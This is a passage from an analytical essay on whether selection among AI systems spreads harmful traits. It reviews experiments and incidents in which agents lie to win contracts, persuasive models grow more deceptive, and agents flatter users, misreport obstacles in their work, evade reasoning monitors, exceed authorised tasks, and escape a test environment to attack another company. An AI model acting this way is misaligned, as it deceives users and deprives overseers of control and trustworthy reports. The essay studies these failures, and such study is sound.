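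The first market supports the economists. Fines for mistakes produced a population of careful agents within 25 rounds, though nobody had designed one. In the second market, accuracy collapsed although no one had rewarded mistakes, because accuracy used up tokens and earned nothing. Real customers surely wouldn't keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten, since anyone can check a sum. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the problem mainly where people can't check the work or don't bother.

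Their figures give a rough idea of how much checking would be enough. Suppose a market charged agents one unit per token and fined them for any mistakes that customers found by checking. The careful agents wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the silent ones and were right 84 percentage points more often. With a fine of 500 units, being careful would save an average of 420 units in fines per answer if customers checked everything, so it would pay only if they checked at least two-thirds of the answers. With a fine of 5,000, they would need to check only about one in 15. Customers who rarely check could therefore still get careful work if the fines are heavy enough.

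The token market also made the agents more alike. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents alive at the end descended from just one of the original 20, which never happened under random replacement. Customers unhappy with one supplier would have found nearly the same product everywhere else. This weakens Hanson's hope that rival AIs will expose one another's faults.

This is still an experiment in breeding, because the researchers set the prices and their program did the copying. But they didn't select for wrong answers, so it resembles Darwin's unconscious selection more than deliberate breeding. They also chose a task in which they already knew that accuracy increases with length. The experiment shows that selection for a trait that lowers costs can ruin a valuable one, but not how often such traits are linked in other kinds of work.

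### Competing for customers and contracts

Besides making careless mistakes, sellers may lie to win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, versions of Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of every text. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, picked the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained each writing model to write more like the winner. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict what the simulated people would say about each text. The texts varied, and the model inherited the style of the successful ones.

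After training with the simulated people's comments, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. A separate language model then checked the texts for falsehoods and harmful advice. The table gives the share of texts with each fault.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
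| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most faults became more common, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The abstract reports relative changes, which make the increases look larger. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to 13 in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

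Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false at the same time, so winning an audience doesn't always require lying. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average, but the average level of disinformation in campaign statements didn't change.

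El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This shows that the models had learned something about persuading people. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description didn't mention. A buyer who received a different material could return the watch and leave a bad review, and a seller with many returns might stop using the model. The participants never received the products, so the experiment leaves out most of what economists think keeps sellers honest.

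When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the request. They found no similar restriction on training models to sell products or win attention. A company that keeps control of its model can therefore keep some traits out of customised versions, but it has to decide which ones.

Lying plays a larger role in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents bid for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, a client, also a language model, chose between two agents. Each agent knew its own true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client knew only what the agents told it. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

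When the instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deception, the models won 2% to 10% of bids before the revision and 20% to 48% after it. Another language model, which could see the true facts, found at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision and in 90% to 98% after it. That share was already so high that it had little room to rise. Win rates rose much more, so the agents may have gained mainly by bidding better. They also lied more often within each session. The share of GPT-5's turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%.

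Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they didn't test whether honest bidders could spread among deceptive ones. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and no agent copied another.

The paper's evidence about honest bidding is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked some agents to look for truthful ways to win. The Gemini agent given this guidance won every bid and lied in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% for Gemini agents without it. But the guided Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five false claims per session, while unguided agents made fewer than four. The paper calls this more intense rhetoric, although its measure counts false claims. The guided agents may have concentrated their lies in fewer turns instead of becoming honest.

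The client in this experiment couldn't visit a bidder's office, call a former customer or remember who had missed the last deadline. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out reputation. A builder who promises a school in six months and delivers it in 18 will find the next contract harder to win, but the experiment can't detect this effect because it stops when the client signs.

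### When cooperation spreads

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) describe an experiment mainly about reputation. Twelve agents running on the same model met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. All the agents would gain if they all gave, but each did better by keeping what it had. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only if others learned of it. The agents could see how a partner had recently treated another agent, and how that other agent had behaved before that.

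After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations. Giving increased in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several improved before collapsing. In the three Claude runs where giving increased, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average. In the other two, it gave away 44% and 47%, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

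The researchers then let agents spend some of their own resources to reduce a partner's, as people often do to punish freeloaders. The option helped Claude agents, who rarely used it. Gemini agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer than before.

These differences might not come from selection at all. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, so the model may tend to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes noted this, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their version with random replacement partly in response. The models, from 2024, are also long out of date. The experiments are still useful for their finding that the same rules of selection can increase cooperation with one model and reduce it with another.

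Two years later, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, removed reputation and used larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models as an assistant and told it to be collective or selfish. The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs, which then played games against one another. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the group. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64, so an individual always does better by keeping the unit.

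The other games have a similar conflict. In one, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half of the players contribute. In the other, players share a resource that grows back if they don't take too much. After each set of games, each user compared results with another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had done better. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times. In the table, 0% welfare is the worst total result a group could get and 100% is the best.

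| Game | Group size | Users with collective assistants at the end | Welfare at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Collective assistants survive better in small groups because some of these groups contain only collective assistants. If half of all users have collective assistants, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them. Such a group does so well that other users copy its members. A group of 64 will almost never consist only of collective assistants, so the selfish ones almost always have someone to exploit.

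In the large public goods groups, 65% of users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini and a selfish instruction. When the researchers had this combination play mostly against itself, the group did almost as badly as possible. Users copied it because it beat the assistants around it, but they were all worse off once most of them had it.

Each user made a choice, but nobody controlled copying across the population. This experiment is closer to a real market than the other language-model experiments are. The assistants never disobeyed anyone, and the selfishness came from the users' instructions, so better obedience would not have helped. Critch had this kind of failure in mind when he argued for changing the process as well as the participants.

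The result depends on users who can't recognise one another, talk or agree on rules. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputation or communication, and the 2024 Claude runs give modest reason to think this could help. Their imitators also follow payoffs alone, with no brand loyalty or switching costs. Varying the strength of imitation changed the numbers, but large groups remained riskier.

Some forms of competition also make fighting pointless. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents could cooperate, attack one another, hoard resources and reproduce. When they competed to survive, attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even at moderate pressure. When all of them survived but competed for mates, attacks disappeared. Because the agents reproduced, this world is closer to the ecosystem scenario than a market with fixed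 prices is. But the paper attributes their behaviour to what the language model had learned from human writing. The agents reacted differently to different circumstances, which they could have done without selection changing them.

Vallinder and Hughes cite a study in which agents ran restaurants in a virtual town and other agents chose where to eat. Competition for customers improved quality. But competing sellers may learn to cooperate against their customers. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. Cooperation among AIs is therefore not a safety measure in itself, and Vallinder and Hughes end their paper by asking how to build agents that cooperate when this helps people but refuse to collude against them.

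### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the experiments described so far, a program or a simulated customer decided which agents to keep, and a language model rewrote their instructions. In some newer systems, the agents do more of this work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving coding program that Boudry and the biologists disagreed about, started with a single agent and produced 80 new ones. The agents all used the same language model and differed only in the code around it, such as the tools for editing files.

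*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which agents were more likely to reproduce if they scored well and less likely if they already had many offspring. This kept less successful lines going in case a later descendant proved useful. The program discarded any agent that could no longer edit code. The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test that covers several programming languages. Versions of the program that couldn't improve their own method of modification, or that built only on the latest agent, did worse.

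The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is strong evidence that inherited improvements can accumulate quickly, which matters for the biologists' argument about speed. It is weaker evidence of the agents' ability to repair software because, as the researchers acknowledge, the language models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks during training. The researchers also set the rules for choosing parents, and the agents could not change them, so Boudry is right to call the process breeding.

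Later systems have changed how agents are bred and what they may edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides which agents to develop based on the productivity of their whole family lines. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. People still measure such systems by their task performance, but they control less of what happens between tests.

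A test of an agent's ability may not show that it has become less cautious. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had an agent work through software tasks for three rounds and save notes on the strategies that had worked. They then gave it a separate set of requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests before it had any notes and 54.4% with its notes available. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had rewarded the agent for being less cautious, but as in the token market, an unmeasured trait changed along with the one that mattered for success.

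Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which an agent could see which of its past actions had earned good ratings from customers. In more than 60% of these cases, leading models repeated what had worked before even though it harmed the user or the company. One service agent offered refunds to customers who hadn't asked for any. The researchers designed the cases to tempt agents in this way, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would do it in ordinary work.

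These agents had no rivals, and no one copied the successful ones, so in the terms of the Price equation the experiment concerns transmission, not selection. Transmission matters to the dispute over correction because the economists' argument depends on new versions of an AI behaving at least as well as the old ones. Developers' retraining may achieve this, but Shao and colleagues found that an AI's updates to itself can do the opposite. When they let models train themselves over 200 steps, safety scores declined throughout. If agents update themselves more often than people retrain them, correction has to make up for the losses from these updates as well as for any advantage that bad behaviour brings.

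### What the researchers held fixed

Most of these experiments were too short for anything very new to evolve. The bidders changed once, the generous and ungenerous agents had ten generations, and the arithmetic market lasted 25 rounds. Willis and colleagues ran theirs for 2,000 generations, but their users could only switch between three models and two attitudes, with strategies drawn from a set the models had written at the start. Their experiment could show which of these would win but could not produce new strategies.

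Harmful traits spread quickly in some of the experiments because they were already present. The arithmetic agents could guess from the beginning, and the bidders already lied. This fits the argument that a trait spreads much sooner if selection doesn't have to create it first. It also means the experiments provide little evidence about traits such as resistance to being switched off, which Hendrycks expects to spread but which agents had no way to develop in any of these markets.

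Simulated customers may notice different lies than people would. Many of them also run on the same kind of language model as the sellers, and a model may prefer writing that resembles its own, a possibility El and Zou raise about their own audience. They also point out that AI assistants might do much of people's shopping in future, in which case a simulated customer would be a good model of the real one. Sellers would then compete to persuade software, and their success would depend less on whether people liked the products.

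Real companies also intervene between one version and the next, which the researchers did not do. Anyone who read the agents' prompts in the token market could have seen the instructions not to show their working. The owner could easily have restored the original prompt, but this would have brought accuracy back only to its starting level of 37%. Accuracy reached 94% only in a market that fined mistakes.

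Leaving people out could make the results look worse or better than they would be in practice. A manager might notice that most of the answers were wrong and replace the silent agents, but one who saw only that the bill had fallen by half might install the same agents in every other department.

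## What deployed AI systems show

AI companies have offered chatbots to the public on a large scale since the end of 2022. In that time, users have complained about models and developers have withdrawn some of them. A few companies do most of the selecting by deciding how to train models, which versions to release and when to retire them. Users affect these decisions mainly through the ratings and usage figures that the companies collect.

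In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright argues that training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. Training keeps the adjustments that raise a model's score, much as evolution keeps useful mutations. But training usually adjusts a single model instead of letting many compete, so in the Price equation it counts as transmission. Selection happens when a company picks one finished version over another.

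### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

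Users' approval had influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. In one stage of training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It then tried the finished update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reaction. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

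OpenAI believes that several changes that each looked beneficial together weakened the influence of the main training score, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose the main score gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have 15% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.56. Three changes of that size would give the ratings 45% of the weight, and the flattering answer would score higher, 0.68 to 0.62. Testing each change separately would not reveal this problem.

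Cowen expected people to spread the AIs that please them, and he thought this would favour decent ones. The GPT-4o update reached everyone else because it pleased people in the trial. A person who is told that a rash plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and regret the plan only months later.

OpenAI watched the update closely after release, changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday, and started to restore the earlier version the next day. This response fits Hanson's prediction that owners will correct AIs that misbehave, because misbehavior loses them money and reputation. But this flaw was easy to see in a single conversation, and OpenAI still had a clean copy of the old version, whereas people in Ely and Szentes's model economy have no such copy. An update that flattered people only slightly more than the last one might have passed the same trial and stayed, and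 the next update would have built on it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would change what counts as success, so it could affect every later version, not only the faulty one. It will work only if OpenAI can measure long-term satisfaction, and users who enjoy flattery may say for years that they are satisfied.

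### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. About a week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests found no increase in sycophancy. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

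This campaign is the closest real case to Hendrycks's prediction that people will be unable to part with some AIs. GPT-4o stayed in service for about six more months because people were attached to it, which did not require the model to have any goals. The version they campaigned for was not the update OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so they were not simply asking for more flattery.

The attachment of a small group of users did not keep GPT-4o running. Although 0.1% of 500 million users is 500,000 people, enough to protest loudly, they accounted for little of the total use. The 0.1% figure also partly reflects OpenAI's own decisions, because the company made newer models the default and limited GPT-4o to paying users. The change to GPT-5 may be the more lasting effect, since a trait that users missed in the old model spread to its successor, as Chrome's fast design spread to Edge. Whether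 that is good for people depends on whether developers can provide the warmth without the flattery.

### The model OpenAI did not release

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, even when user trials looked good. It blocked one in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

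Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the decision, which was also the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI held its model back despite this pressure, so it does not give up safety whenever a rival is close.

However, OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for that week. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an upgrade, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its only product.

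Asianet Newsable reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also largely overcome what OpenAI calls "model laziness". The two changes may be connected, though OpenAI has not said so. An agent that gives up less easily will finish more jobs, but it may also be more likely to use tools it was never told it could use. If so, developers who train for persistence because customers want it will also get some overreach, just as the token market in the arithmetic experiment produced wrong answers by rewarding short ones.

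OpenAI kept the model's underlying system for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the cancellation. How a developer gets from a failed version to one that passes affects how much the pass means. Suppose each round of retraining has a 20% chance of removing a flaw, and a model that still has the flaw has a 10% chance of passing the tests anyway. If the developer retrains until a version passes, that version will still have the flaw about 29% of the time. If retraining works half the time, the figure drops to 9% with the same tests, because flawed models get fewer chances to pass.

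Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, so a related, perhaps milder, fault remained in the version that customers got.

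GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as this continues, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI detected and published these changes. But these abilities would make later test results less trustworthy.

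### A promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

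The condition makes commercial sense. A company 12 months ahead of its rivals can stop for three months and still lead by nine, but a company one month ahead would end up two months behind, and the rival that overtook it might be less careful. But this makes the promise weakest when companies are most evenly matched. Hanson thinks similar AIs from many suppliers will keep any one of them in check, but under Anthropic's new rule, having evenly matched rivals also removes a reason to stop.

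This is better evidence for Hendrycks than the Pinto or the Boeing airliner, because Anthropic named competition in the rule itself and nobody picked the case after a disaster. But it is evidence about a promise, not about how carefully the company builds its models. A company can also pause without having promised to. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls the pause brief and reports that OpenAI resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

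Competition seems to have left these companies room for delays of weeks but much less for open-ended ones. In September 2026 the heads of both companies joined calls for the whole industry to slow down. One would expect this from a firm that was willing to accept a limit if it also bound its rivals, but feared accepting it alone. A leading firm might also do this to hold back the firms behind it, and the statements don't show which motive applied.

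### Who builds the next model

The developers in these episodes are people, but AIs now do a growing part of their work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared programs in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

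Both figures come from a company that sells Claude as a programmer, and no outsider has checked them. Claude's share of the code also doesn't show how much work people have given up. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%, though the engineer writes as much as before. People may also choose the 400 lines, review them and reject many others. The research figure covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings. A model might rate work by a similar model too highly, for the same reason that simulated customers may prefer writing like their own.

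Even so, the increase within six months is large. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has also released its first model to reach the company's "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI, GPT-6.2 Astra. These advances make Harris's model, in which AIs design their successors and people only allocate the computing power, less remote than it would have seemed in 2024.

Anthropic's staff still have more control than the people in that model do. They decide which research to pursue, and they can reject a design as well as refuse it computing power. They would lose some of that control if they approved work they no longer had time to understand. Claude could also influence its successors without intending to. If it wrote the program that scores a new model's answers, and that program slightly favoured answers in Claude's style, the new model would inherit the style and might write the next scoring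 program. In the Price equation this is a transmission bias. Every copy would have it, so competition among copies would not remove it.

### Copying without permission

People decide how many copies of Claude or ChatGPT run. Boudry and his critics agree that it would be much more dangerous if AIs could decide this themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities AIs would need to do so. In controlled settings, success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

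A rise of that size has a large effect because copying takes several steps, and the chances of success multiply. Suppose spreading outside the laboratory required five steps in a row, each as difficult as the tests. At 5% per step, one attempt in 3.2 million would succeed. At 60%, about one in 13 would. An AI that could make 13 attempts before anyone shut it down would then, on average, replace itself, and one that could make 26 would double its numbers each generation.

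Owners of real networks look for intruders, so copying itself would probably be harder for an AI there than in a controlled test, and it would get fewer attempts. A high score on such a test measures what an AI can do when asked. It doesn't show that any AI tries to copy itself unasked, or that the copies would last.

Copying alone would also not be enough for natural selection, because identical copies would all spread at the same rate. An AI able to rewrite its own instructions could quickly produce copies that differed. The evaluations therefore measure progress towards one part of the ecosystem scenario, copying without human help, but do not measure how fast the copies would change.

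### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

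The agents copied ideas, cooperated and ignored their limits, so the episode looks like the start of the ecosystem scenario. Lewontin's conditions help determine whether it was.

The agents varied at least in behaviour, since about 500 of them did not join. This need not reflect any lasting difference, because copies of one model behave differently if they receive different tasks or read different messages.

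Inheritance is harder to find, because no agent in METR's account had offspring. But agents can also inherit ideas by picking them up from one another, and *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay about the incident, suggests that this may have happened. The essay cites research by Douglas and colleagues which found that a language model's idea of what it is, such as one running copy or a whole family of models, is unstable and affects its behaviour. Talking to someone with a particular view of what the model is can change that idea. Agents that read a group's messages may therefore have come to see themselves as members.

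That would mean the messages were spreading, rather than the agents. An investigator could look for this by comparing agents that read a call to join with agents that did not. If 400 of 500 readers joined (80%) but only 300 of 700 non-readers did (43%), that would suggest the idea passed from agent to agent. If about 58% of both groups joined, it would be more likely that copies of the same model reached the same conclusion separately. Even a gap between 80% and 43% could mislead, because agents already inclined to join might be more likely to read the messages.

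The third condition, different rates of spread, requires some of these ideas or agents to leave more successors than others over time. The intrusion lasted days before OpenAI contained the agents. Unless their notes or transcripts went into later training, whatever they had learned from one another was then lost. The intrusion therefore shows many similar agents misbehaving at once, perhaps with some short-lived spread of ideas among them, but it doesn't show natural selection among AIs.

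Programs that breed prompts, like the one in the arithmetic market, do meet all three conditions. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions that researchers have used such programs to find prompts that defeat chatbots' safety rules. This selects for harmful traits, but people choose the goal and can stop the program.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, like Boudry, trace agents' behaviour to the human writing that models learn from. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), they compare language models to the oral epics of Homer's time, which singers recomposed from stock characters and episodes at each performance. On this view, an agent can commit a break-in because its situation resembles one in a story, even if AIs have no history of competing with each other.

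A habit taken from human stories can still become more common if agents that have it stay in use, and less common if developers train it away. OpenAI tried to do the latter, and the intrusion prompted it to build a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The company's safety overview attributes the improvement to changes at several stages, from the model's initial training data to the scoring of its answers.

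If the result holds outside the test, the correction was fast. Yet less than a month later OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it failed to stay within its authorised tasks. It had not reliably inherited the improvement. Developers may have to correct the same trait in each generation, and the example of the rule-breaking agents showed why it matters that they keep doing so.

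The intrusion also bears on whether owners notice misbehaviour first, because the victim knew about the harm before the owner knew whose AI had caused it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hanson would use liability law to deal with harm to outsiders, but a victim can sue only after somebody has identified the source, and a less forthcoming company might not have disclosed its role.

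According to an Institute for Law & AI announcement of an event on containment failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed serious incidents of agents escaping their limits in the weeks before 24 August 2026. Some of the clustering probably came from companies checking their own records after the first disclosure, which is a useful effect of having rivals. But incidents would also cluster if rival models shared the same flaws.

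### What a short record can miss

Known incidents make correction look more effective than it is. Suppose a company's models have 20 flaws, ten obvious and ten hard to see, and the company finds and fixes all the obvious ones and one of the hidden ones. The public will know of 11 flaws, all of them fixed, and may conclude that correction always works, although the company has fixed only 55% of the flaws. GPT-4o's flattery was an obvious flaw, but it would be hard to see that a model gave slightly worse advice to people who rarely complain.

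Weak selection would also be hard to see over so few generations. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose AI products generally changed at that rate, and rule-breaking agents started at 10% of the total. With a 20% advantage in spreading at each update, they would reach about 22% after five updates, which careful observers might notice. With a 2% advantage, they would reach 10.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in most surveys, but they would still make up half of the total after 111 updates.

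The public also sees few of the versions that developers reject. OpenAI announced that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but companies try many candidates that outsiders never hear of. To estimate what selection favours, researchers need to know which versions a company rejected and why, as well as which it released. Developers that rejected every deceptive candidate might release models much like those of developers that never tested for deception but happened to have few deceptive candidates. The ancestry records that Rana and Singh propose would help most if they included rejected versions.

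The largest gap in the evidence is that companies have mostly set the terms on which their own models succeed or fail. There is little experience yet of agents from many owners meeting in an open market. Ben Bariach and Harry Law's *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (*Noema*, November 2026) uses a fishing example to imagine such a market. A hundred boats hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They fear that where there are no fines or reputations, well-behaved agents will be at the same disadvantage against less scrupulous ones, so making each model safe will not make the whole population safe.

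If one in ten of the captains who turned back copied the others after each trip, fewer than half the fleet would heed the warning after six more trips. If the harbour fined each boat that ignored the warning more than its catch was worth, captains would instead copy those who turned back. Bariach and Law are right to want more attention to the rules that agents operate under. Their claim that agents have no rules is too strong for agents that act for companies, since a court can fine a company whose agent breaks the law. The claim fits agents whose owners nobody can identify. Finding the owner can take time even when it is a famous company, as four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery.

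Bariach and Law write about what agents "will soon face", and their fishing fleet example is a thought experiment. Testing it would require several years of data on agents from competing companies in the same market, including how often each agent refused a profitable but harmful job and whether its owner then kept or replaced it.

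## Whether being outcompeted by AIs would be a catastrophe

Data on agents from rival companies could show which kinds of AI spread, but not how much people should mind if those AIs eventually outcompeted humanity. Hanson and Hendrycks both think AIs could become richer and more powerful than humans, but Hanson is fairly calm about this while Hendrycks is alarmed. They disagree partly about facts, such as what the successful AIs would be like, and partly about what makes a future good.

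### Hanson's case that AIs are our descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that people fear AIs because evolution taught them to fear powerful strangers who might compete with them. He thinks this fear is misplaced because people are creating the AIs themselves. He calls AIs "literally our descendants" and says that natural selection favours supporting one's descendants, however strange they are.

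Hanson counts as a gene anything in a person that shapes how they and their descendants behave. In this sense, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and he expects those AIs to pass the traits on to the AIs they help build. Some critics called this a crazy metaphor. He replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, which covers more than evolution through DNA.

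Hendrycks also applies Darwin this broadly, so he can hardly object. But kin selection favours close relatives, and an AI that learned English from people but doesn't care about them would be a distant one. Hanson's argument therefore works only if AIs keep the traits people value, and competition might remove those traits. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) illustrates this with "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a virus's RNA everything it needed to copy itself in a test tube. Over many generations it lost most of its length, because shorter strands copied faster. Sotala suspects that AIs with no duty to respect human life could outcompete the others in the same way.

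Hanson also asks readers to imagine someone who wants to stop people from ever leaving Earth, in case their descendants in space grow numerous and attack those who stayed behind. He thinks this would be a mistake, because there are no space people yet and so no rivalry in which to take sides. He allows an exception for those who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, this exception covers almost everyone. A couple with two children can expect those children to compete for jobs and land with AIs that will have inherited very little from that particular couple.

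In his earlier essay on AI fears, Hanson traced some of the worry to a fear of change in general. People have mostly benefited from change so far, but they may have been lucky. He thought a proposal to limit all change might deserve consideration, though he didn't think AI was the fundamental problem. Values have always shifted with circumstances. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate in which one speaker said that farmers' values had replaced foragers' values, and that growing wealth had since partly reversed the change.

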